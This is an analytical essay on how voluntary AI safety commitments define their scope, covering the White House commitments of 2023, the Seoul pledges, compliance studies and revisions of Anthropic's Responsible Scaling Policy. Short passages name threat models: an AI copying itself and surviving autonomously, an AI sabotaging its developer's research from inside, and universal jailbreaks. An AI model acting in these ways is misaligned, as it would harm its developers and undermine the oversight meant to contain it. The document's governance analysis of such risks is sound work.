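# Which models and deployments voluntary AI safety commitments cover

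## What a scope clause decides and how one can be written

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company, not required by law, about how it will test, secure and report on its models. Some companies make these promises alone, in a policy on their own website. Others make them jointly or to a government. Seven American companies agreed a list with the White House in July 2023, and sixteen companies from several countries signed another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These arrangements have practical advantages for governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies can try different ways of reaching a goal, and that one text can serve countries with very different legal systems. The paper also notes that nobody can impose a penalty for non-compliance, and that often nobody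 is responsible for monitoring compliance.

Few voluntary AI safety commitments cover everything a company builds. A commitment's scope clause sets which companies, models, deployments and risks it covers, and from when. The clause may be only a sentence long, but it is central to many later disputes, because a company accused of breaking a promise can either show that it kept the promise or reply that the promise never applied. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models with improved programming skills, without the safety report that usually accompanies its releases. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch, in a statement that AllSides (2025) carried, that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". CyberScoop noted that OpenAI had published such reports for its earlier fine-tuned models. Whether the spokesperson's answer holds depends on what "frontier model" means. Loosely,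 it is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time, but companies, governments and researchers have defined it in at least five different ways since 2023.

### Frameworks and system cards

Companies make most of their promises in two kinds of document. One is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before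 OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, regardless of release plans.

A system card, or model card, reports one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, for instance, describes how the company built and trained the model, evaluated its capabilities and strengthened its safety. A card can also show how the categories in a developer's safety framework apply to a particular model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) records that the model was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. Outsiders rarely see the tests themselves, so a missing card is often their first sign that the company may not have fully kept a promise, or that it thinks the promise does not apply.

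### Five questions for any scope clause

A commitment's scope consists of the companies it binds, the models, deployments and risks it covers, and the date from which it applies.

A list of signatories usually settles which companies a commitment covers, and a company that did not sign has no obligations under it, however capable its models. A list can also include the wrong firms. Wang and colleagues found that some signatories of the White House commitments had promised to guard model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) although they largely do not develop models. Defining coverage by company size would be worse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, warns that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are small by head count, and that a size threshold could miss a firm like China's DeepSeek while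 including a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI.

*Deployments.* A model passes through several stages, and a promise can attach to any of them:

| Stage | Who can use the model |
|---|---|
| Training | Nobody outside the development team; the model is still changing |
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and systems, often before any release |
| Limited preview | Selected customers, testers or officials |
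| General release | The public, through an app or a programming interface, while the developer keeps the weights |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the weights, which the developer cannot then recall |

External deployment begins with the limited preview. Companies do not always use these labels strictly (OpenAI called the release of GPT-4.5 a "research preview"), and some models skip stages.

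One document can set different duties for different stages of a model's development and release. In the September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, for "major public releases", and public reports for significant public releases. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Under this wording, a company that used a new model only in-house would have to guard its weights but would not have to publish a report. The wording of the Seoul commitments goes further. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories undertook to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, which leaves assessment at the earlier stages largely to the company's judgement. Ee and O'Brien,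 in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, observed that the White House text of July 2023 contained no rule on how a company should decide whether to open its weights.

Internal use is the easiest stage to leave out of a scope clause, but the omission is hard to justify. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. For example, a thief can steal it from the company's servers. The paper recommends that outside auditors examine internal deployment along with public products.

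Frameworks differ more in the risks they cover than their similar titles suggest. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's also covers AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A test showing that a model was unusually good at manipulating people could therefore trigger duties under Google DeepMind's framework but not under Meta's.

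A commitment needs a start date and, preferably, an end date. The White House signatories meant theirs to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France. Companies also revise their frameworks, so anyone judging a release has to check which version was in force on the day of the release.

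### Five ways to mark out the models

Drafters have had the most trouble deciding which models a promise covers. There are five basic ways to define that scope. The last comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026 and which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| The commitment covers a model if it is | Example |
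|---|---|
| More capable than all rivals | The White House text of July 2023, which Wang and colleagues quote: models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" |
| More capable than the company's own best | The White House text of September 2023: models overall more powerful than the signatory's most advanced one |
| Above an amount of training compute | The EU AI Act's line at 10²⁵ operations, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes it |
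| Above a capability threshold | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*: able to help people with basic technical training significantly in making weapons of mass destruction |
| Designated by an official | The order in the Federal Register: the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" |

When a scope clause compares a model with its rivals, small changes of wording can change which models are covered. If a model has to be *more powerful* than everything on the market, a competitor's launch a week earlier can take it out of scope. The Seoul text covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so it includes a close runner-up. *Our mission*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, is looser still. It defines a frontier model as one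 that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. The Forum chose this definition to admit more members than the current leaders. Brundage and colleagues use a similar one-year window and apply it to whole systems as well as models.

Comparing a model with its maker's own best makes coverage depend on who built it. A leading company's second-best model is not covered, even if it is more dangerous than a weak company's improved model, which is. Both White House versions also depend on the word "overall", and the September text gives no way to measure it. A model that is better than its predecessor at programming but worse at everything else could be interpreted as covered or not.

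A scope clause can use a number instead of an adjective by setting a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. How high to set it depends on how cautious the drafter wants to be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes thresholds above, at and below the frontier, which then lay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, used 10²⁶ and so targeted only models larger than any then in use. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ was at the frontier of that time. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to get the same ability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that "effective compute" adjusts for this, so that models from different years can be compared.

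Regulators have mostly chosen compute thresholds and companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. A framework can use both. A capability threshold applies only after someone has tested the model, so a framework built on such thresholds also needs a clear rule for deciding which models to test. Without one, its scope is incomplete, however careful the thresholds are. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly uses compute to identify models for scrutiny, and capability to help decide whether a company may go ahead with one.

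When an official designates which models are covered, the company no longer decides whether its own model qualifies, at least in principle. Under the 2026 order, agencies were to build a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities. Developers who join the voluntary framework may ask the government whether a model qualifies, but the order doesn't require them to. They may also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

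### Five tests of a good line

No wording is best for every purpose, but five tests show where each is strong or weak:

1. Can the company tell in advance that the commitment covers its model?
2. Can an outsider check?
3. Does the line follow the risk?
4. Can a company avoid it cheaply?
5. Does it stay current?

Some duties would take effect too late if a developer did not know in advance that a commitment covered its model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this consideration "determination time". A developer can estimate training compute while it is still drawing up the budget, but it learns a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and its effect on society only after release. A promise about how a company will handle training therefore cannot sensibly depend on facts that emerge only afterward. Defining scope by comparison with rivals' models is also unreliable,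 since a rival's unexpected announcement may change which models are covered.

Voluntary commitments are weakest on outside checking. The California working group points to an earlier AI rule in New York that let regulated firms decide for themselves whether they were in scope. This led to what researchers call null compliance, in which a firm publishes nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the rule or judged itself exempt. The same problem arises when a company interprets its own scope clause. A numerical threshold does not solve it alone, because compute-based regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Outsiders with access to the model can sometimes repeat a capability test. If the threshold is classified, they have no test to repeat, and Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps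 in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that journalists, academics and smaller companies will not even know where the line is.

A scope line can fail to track risk by burdening harmless models or by missing dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition would leave out a specialised model, trained on particular kinds of data, that has dangerous abilities in one field but scores poorly on general benchmarks. A compute threshold doesn't measure how widely a developer distributes a model or what people use it for. Its advantages are administrative. Though compute is an imperfect proxy, it is easier to apply and explain than a direct measure of risk, and companies can predict which side of the line they will fall on. This explains why the California working group would keep compute as a first filter, if legislators use it at all, but would not rely on it alone.

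Most companies will presumably stay inside a commitment if escaping it means giving up a valuable product, but a commitment they can escape by choosing different words depends on their goodwill. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities with training compute below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or use more computing power when the model runs. This is not evidence that any company has used these techniques to escape a rule, but several are ordinary engineering, so a company might fall below a compute threshold without trying to. Comparative wording is even easier to avoid, because a company could describe a new model as smaller or more specialised than its flagship.

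A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that training compute for frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months. At that pace, the frontier moves from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about twenty months, and a threshold that covered only a few leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers train capable models using less compute than the threshold. A threshold defined relative to the state of the art adjusts automatically, though Brundage and colleagues warn that it would cover very few systems if progress slowed. The California working group proposes letting policymakers change both the threshold and the metric. Companies hold that power over their own frameworks, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, so a company can change a threshold because it is inconvenient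 as well as because it is outdated.

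## The White House commitments of 2023: models more powerful than the current frontier

The White House commitments were the first major safety promises that leading AI companies made to a government, and companies joined them in three rounds. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight promises, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Tim Fist observed in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary from the security think tank CNAS, that the seven included most of the companies with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems.

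The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the more mixed group that followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) does not specify whether Apple accepted the July or September 2023 text, and the two define their scope differently.

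### Which commitments depend on scope

The eight commitments are the same in both versions, apart from some qualifications that the White House added in September.

| Commitment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by staff and outside experts | Major public releases of new models "within scope" |
| Sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | The company as a whole |
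| Protecting model weights | Unreleased models "in scope" |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Systems "within scope", or AI systems added to an existing reward programme |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Public systems "within scope" launched once the marking method exists |
| Publishing reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | Significant public releases of new models "within scope" |
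| Research on societal risks such as bias | The company as a whole |
| Using frontier AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | The company as a whole |

The scope clause applies "where commitments mention particular models", but none of the eight commitments names a model. The detailed wording mostly resolves this by attaching "within scope" or "in scope" to five of them. The other three apply to a company whatever it builds. For example, a signatory with no model in scope would still have to join a forum on safety standards and support research on societal risks.

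Anyone who read only the press material could easily have missed the limit. In the White House fact sheet of September 2023, the companies promise to test "their AI systems before their release", with no restriction to the most powerful ones. This would lead a member of the public to expect tests of every product, even though a company lawyer who had read the full text would expect tests of very few.

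### The two scope clauses compared

Both clauses cover only "generative models", which produce text, images or other content. In July, these models had to be more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which the White House illustrated with OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. In September, the White House replaced these examples with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

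The comparison probably changed because many of the September signatories were well behind the frontier. Under the July wording, a company such as Salesforce could have signed every commitment and gone years without releasing a model it had promised to test or report on. The September wording covers any model that is better overall than the company's own previous best.

In some cases, however, the September clause is narrower. The July examples refer to "released" models, whereas the September clause refers to models the company has "produced". Suppose a leading company builds a very strong model, keeps it in-house, and sells a weaker version that still beats everything on the market. The July clause covers the weaker version because it surpasses every released model, but the September clause does not, because the company has already produced something better.

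The September text also softened some duties. Companies would red-team in ways consistent with privacy laws and their contracts, and would concentrate on the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new passage in the introduction recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Tailoring duties to the company and the model is sensible up to a point, since Adobe has little reason to test an image generator for the ability to copy itself, but the text leaves each company to decide what is relevant.

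It is unclear whether the September clause replaced the July one for the original seven companies. Wang and colleagues describe the White House as having "modified the scope of the commitments", which suggests a single rule for everyone, but OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July clause. The difference hardly mattered to OpenAI in 2023, because GPT-4 was both its own best model and, in Fist's view, the best general-purpose system anywhere. It mattered a great deal to Inflection, because a new Inflection model that beat its predecessor but not GPT-4 would have been in scope under the September text but not under the July one.

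### What "overall" and "current" leave open

Neither text gives a measure for "overall more powerful" or names anyone to judge it, so in practice each company decides for itself. The July text gives a separate example for image generation, which suggests that a company should compare models of the same kind, but it offers no comparison for video, speech or scientific data.

Specialised models are the most worrying omission. Fist concluded that the July scope would exclude general models that only equalled GPT-4 (the Seoul commitments later included these) and apparently also narrow systems without GPT-4's breadth. His CNAS colleague Caleb Withers gave the example of researchers who used a generative drug-discovery tool to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such a tool cannot write an essay or a computer program, so on any ordinary reading it is not "overall" more powerful than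 GPT-4. Yet chemical weapons are among the risks the companies promised to test for.

Fist defended the limit on practical grounds, arguing that far more people can build narrow systems than frontier ones, so a government could never collect promises from all of them. That is true, but it does not explain why the seven companies that signed could not have promised to test their own narrow systems.

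Whether the commitments cover a small model depends mainly on the word "current", which could refer to the day the company signed or the day it releases the model.

| | "Current" means the signing date | "Current" means the release date |
|---|---|---|
| July text | Any model better than everything on the market in July 2023 | Only a model better than everything on the market when it comes out |
| September text | Any model better than the company's best in September 2023 | Only a model better than the company's best when it comes out |

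A company that signed in July 2023 could release a cheap, small model in 2025 that outperforms every model available at signing but is weaker than the flagship released alongside it. The small model is in scope if "current" means the signing date, but out of scope if it means the release date, since the company's own flagship is better.

The wording supports both readings. The list of named models seems to describe the frontier as of July 2023. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, interprets the commitments as applying only to the next generation of models, which also fits a fixed starting point. But a "frontier" normally moves, and the White House named the models only as examples.

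Under a moving comparison, a company's duty to protect a model's weights lapses if a rival launches something better while the model is still being trained, although the weights may be just as dangerous if stolen. A fixed comparison extends duties meant for a handful of powerful systems to ordinary ones, because almost every new model surpasses GPT-4 as the technology improves. The fixed comparison still seems better for a promise that might have to last for years, because outsiders can identify the models of July 2023 and a company cannot escape its duties when a competitor releases a better model first.

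Both readings exclude models already on the market. Meta had released Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, in the same week as the July announcement. Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant appeared online within a day. The July commitments on testing and reporting did not cover Llama 2, both because Meta had already released it and because it was not more powerful than GPT-4.

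### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether the sixteen signatories had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the language of the White House text. Public reporting, for instance, became seven indicators, including whether a company reports a model's limitations and whether it reports safety evaluations. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers cite the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of the disagreement. Since two careful readers with no stake in the result differed on almost a quarter of the judgements, a company has ample room to interpret the text in its own favour.

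The study counted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. It excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company could control its own score.

The researchers scored each company on its flagship model at that date, because the September clause refers to a company's most advanced model and the July clause names several companies' flagships. They did not check whether each flagship was more powerful than the industry frontier or than its predecessor. They scored Salesforce's XGen, for example, although it almost certainly fell outside the July clause. For companies that generally do not build models, they scored a system instead, such as Palantir's AIP. The results therefore show how well companies documented the promised practices for their main product, whether or not the promise applied to it.

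| Joined | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37%, Scale AI 37% or 40%, Palantir 37% or 47% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The sixteen companies averaged 53%. (The paper gives two different scores for Scale AI and for Palantir.) Early signatories scored higher, but probably not because they signed earlier. Six of the seven companies that signed in July belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six averaged 74%. Inflection, the seventh, scored no higher than the weakest September signatories. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's business practices. The Forum may also have helped its members comply, since it published some documents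 for that purpose. The scores cannot show whether signing changed any company's behaviour, because nobody knows what the companies would have done otherwise.

The average score was highest for the commitment to mark audio and images, at 92%, and lowest for the commitment to protect model weights. The average was 64% for public reporting, 55% for research on societal risks, 53% for information sharing, 35% each for red-teaming and work on society's greatest challenges, and 34% for rewards for reporting flaws.

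How the researchers scored commitments that did not apply to a company affects the figures at both ends of the range. Eight of the sixteen companies did not make audio or image models, so they could pass the marking commitment by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. For weight security, the paper gives an average of 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks because, to the researchers' knowledge, it was not a frontier developer, but elsewhere the paper lists it among eleven companies that scored zero. The average is 17% if Palantir is counted as zero and 22.9%, more than a third higher, if it is counted as a pass. The same difference in scoring explains why Palantir has two overall scores.

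### Failing to disclose and failing to comply

A zero in the study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it. It could restrict access to its weights and watch for disloyal employees without publishing anything about either, perhaps because the details could help a thief. The commitment to protect weights did not require companies to disclose how they did so. A zero on that commitment shows that outsiders cannot check compliance, which is a serious weakness in the arrangement, but it isn't evidence of a breach.

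The public reporting commitment is a promise to publish, so the study's most damaging result is that eleven of the sixteen companies received no credit for reporting safety evaluations of their flagships. This result gets little attention in the study. Some companies could reply that their flagship was never in scope, and under the July clause several would be right. Under the September clause, a company using the same defence would have to argue that its flagship was no more powerful overall than its previous best model, which few would want to say publicly.

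High scores need similar caution, because companies earned points for what their documents describe, not for how well their practices work. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers were stricter about information sharing. Meta claimed to have met that commitment by publishing material about its models, but it received no credit because the researchers required sharing beyond what was already public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list.

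In July 2023, Fist asked for a way for companies to prove compliance, especially in security, where a measure on paper may fall far short of stopping an attacker. The White House did not create one. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish, after six months, a report on what they did for each commitment.

### After the Biden administration

Neither text has an expiry date or ties the commitments to the president who obtained them. The clause that keeps the commitments in effect until regulation replaces them does not specify which country's regulations would count, how much they would have to cover, or who would decide.

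The Biden administration evidently did not think its executive order of October 2023 met the condition, though one could argue that it did, since the order also dealt with the safety of powerful models. Nine months after the order, the administration announced that Apple had signed the commitments and called them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". President Trump later rescinded the order, but as Wang and colleagues point out, this did not undo the commitments. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in 2026 is also voluntary, so it is hard to see it as the regulation the clause refers to.

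The 2023 commitments contain no procedure for withdrawing, so a company can let them lapse without saying so. In early 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that Anthropic had deleted several of them from the transparency hub on its website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the company appeared to have given no notice. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then stated that it still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Until he did, outsiders had no way to tell whether Anthropic had abandoned the commitments or only edited its website.

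## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a company that sets and revises its own scope

The Responsible Scaling Policy is the frontier safety framework that Anthropic applies to its Claude models. Anthropic writes, interprets and amends the policy itself, unlike the list of promises that the White House obtained from many companies at once. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the policy was the first framework of its kind, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on such frameworks. Changes to the policy's wording can therefore matter well beyond Anthropic.

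Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The changelog in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes in each.

| Version | Date | Main changes to scope or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three; new threshold for speeding up AI research |
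| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of attacker that security must withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with regular Risk Reports and no unconditional pledge to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
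| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Automated research threshold revised again; Risk Reports describe models as of a date up to 30 days before publication |

### When a model needed a full assessment

Anthropic originally used effective compute to decide when to test a model. The forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the 2023 version, in which the company promised to evaluate its models "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". Anthropic also promised an evaluation every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but allowed six months of such improvements to accumulate before an evaluation. Anthropic explained that the three-month cycle had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing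 over thorough testing.

Suppose Anthropic trains a model with three times the compute of the last one it fully assessed. If its algorithms have also become 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute has risen by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times, and the model needs a full assessment. If the algorithms are unchanged, effective compute has only tripled, and Anthropic can wait until six months of other improvements have accumulated. Anthropic can't avoid an assessment by scaling up in smaller steps, because each model is compared with the last one fully assessed, so a threefold increase followed by a 1.5-fold increase also counts as 4.5.

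The two triggers would often have come at about the same time. In the March 2025 version, Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train frontier models had grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, and that algorithms had become about 2.8 times as efficient each year. At those rates, effective compute grows almost twelvefold a year and quadruples in about seven months.

This scope clause was better than the White House's because Anthropic could estimate in advance whether a planned model would need a full assessment, and a competitor's launch didn't change the answer. But outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own figures, as they do with other compute thresholds. Small differences in the estimate could also determine whether a model needed a full assessment. With three times the compute, a 1.3-fold efficiency gain leaves a model just below the threshold, while a 1.4-fold gain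 puts it above.

The forum post raised a different objection, to the word "routinely". Under the 2024 version, Anthropic would routinely carry out a preliminary assessment to see whether either trigger had been reached and, if so, do a full one. The post argued that promising a full assessment at least every six months would have been stronger. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that they did not see the problem. The objection has some merit, because a company that does the preliminary assessment late will also be late to find out that a full one is due.

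Anthropic did miss some of its own requirements. When it published the 2024 version, Anthropic disclosed four lapses from the first year:

- It completed its latest evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the specified tests of autonomy without first updating the policy, which the old wording arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers.
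- In one field, it had not designed the tests to show that models were a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, as the policy required.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. The employee on LessWrong was blunter about the third and acknowledged that the tests had significantly underestimated the models, which were still far from the thresholds. Anthropic dealt with the late evaluations partly by doubling the interval, and replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement for informal estimates. Both changes had technical justifications, but they also made the policy easier to comply with. Outsiders knew about the lapses mainly because Anthropic chose to publish them.

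### What followed when a model reached a threshold

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, most of the argument was about ASL-3, which has one standard for security against theft and another for deployment. Anthropic first did a full assessment and decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold. To decide that it had not, the company had to make a positive case that the model was still far enough from the threshold. If the model needed stronger safeguards, Anthropic assessed whether they were good enough, then either continued with deployment and further scaling or restricted both.

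The deployment standard depended on who would use the model. Safeguards had to pass intensive red-teaming before general release. Access controls and monitoring together were enough for internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted customers.

Anthropic also changed which abilities led to ASL-3. The first version of the policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that would prompt only more testing and faster preparation, because it now believed that the level of ability it had originally described did not justify ASL-3.

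### Which attackers security had to withstand

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote about the ASL-3 security standard and described the change as a minor revision. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and also sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

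The timing is open to an obvious objection, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard just before having to meet it for Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3 protections. A promise to apply strong safeguards at a threshold is worth much less if the company can redefine those safeguards as a model reaches it.

Anthropic reasoned that these insiders made little difference to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. The weapons threshold mainly concerned many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of defeating the safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The main danger at the AI research threshold was that an AI system might sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require stealing the weights.

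The argument about AI research is convincing, but the one about weapons is weaker. An employee who stole the weights could publish them, and anyone who downloaded them would have a model without safeguards. Theft by one person could then cause the wide access that Anthropic was worried about. The company may still have been right that a jailbreak was more likely, but its short explanation does not address the possibility that stolen weights would be published.

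### What the Risk Reports cover

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

The new policy relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These describe the dangers its models pose, the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. In version 3.4, effective compute no longer determines which models the company must assess. A Risk Report must cover every model that is publicly available on its coverage date. It must also cover any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed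 those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

This scope is broader than the White House clause's because it includes internal deployment and doesn't require a public model to outperform any other. It still leaves much to Anthropic's judgement. If employees use a new model to write code under supervision, the company decides whether the extra risk is "significant". Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days of its determination, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. Unusual skill in biology does not bring an internal model into scope, because the clause for internal models mentions only misalignment and automated research.

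### The end of the unconditional pledge to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarized the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks at acceptable levels. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

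Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some circumstances, described in an appendix on competitors. The provisions mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
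| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

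Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are both about to build a highly capable model. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and the rival cannot show that its own model is safe. Competition is most dangerous in this case, which is also the one Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations exists, and a promise that depends on "clear evidence" does not apply when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's framework also has a competitor clause, with different conditions.

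The definition of "highly capable" also leaves out a model that could help people with little training make biological weapons but could not automate AI research. Anthropic says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections against that danger, but it does not promise in the appendix to delay such a model if the protections prove inadequate.

Some internal checks remain. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models would pose similar dangers anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also explain how the comparison with competitors affected the decision. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances if it sees fit.

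### The arguments over version 3.0

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If the most careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The person who led the policy's rewrite also argued, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

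GovAI gave the change qualified support. It thought a company did better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, but that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the new policy and how other companies reacted.

Critics objected that the old pledge was valuable because it did not depend on competitors. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists Nathan Calvin's reasons for doubting what kind of company Anthropic is, which include the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop.

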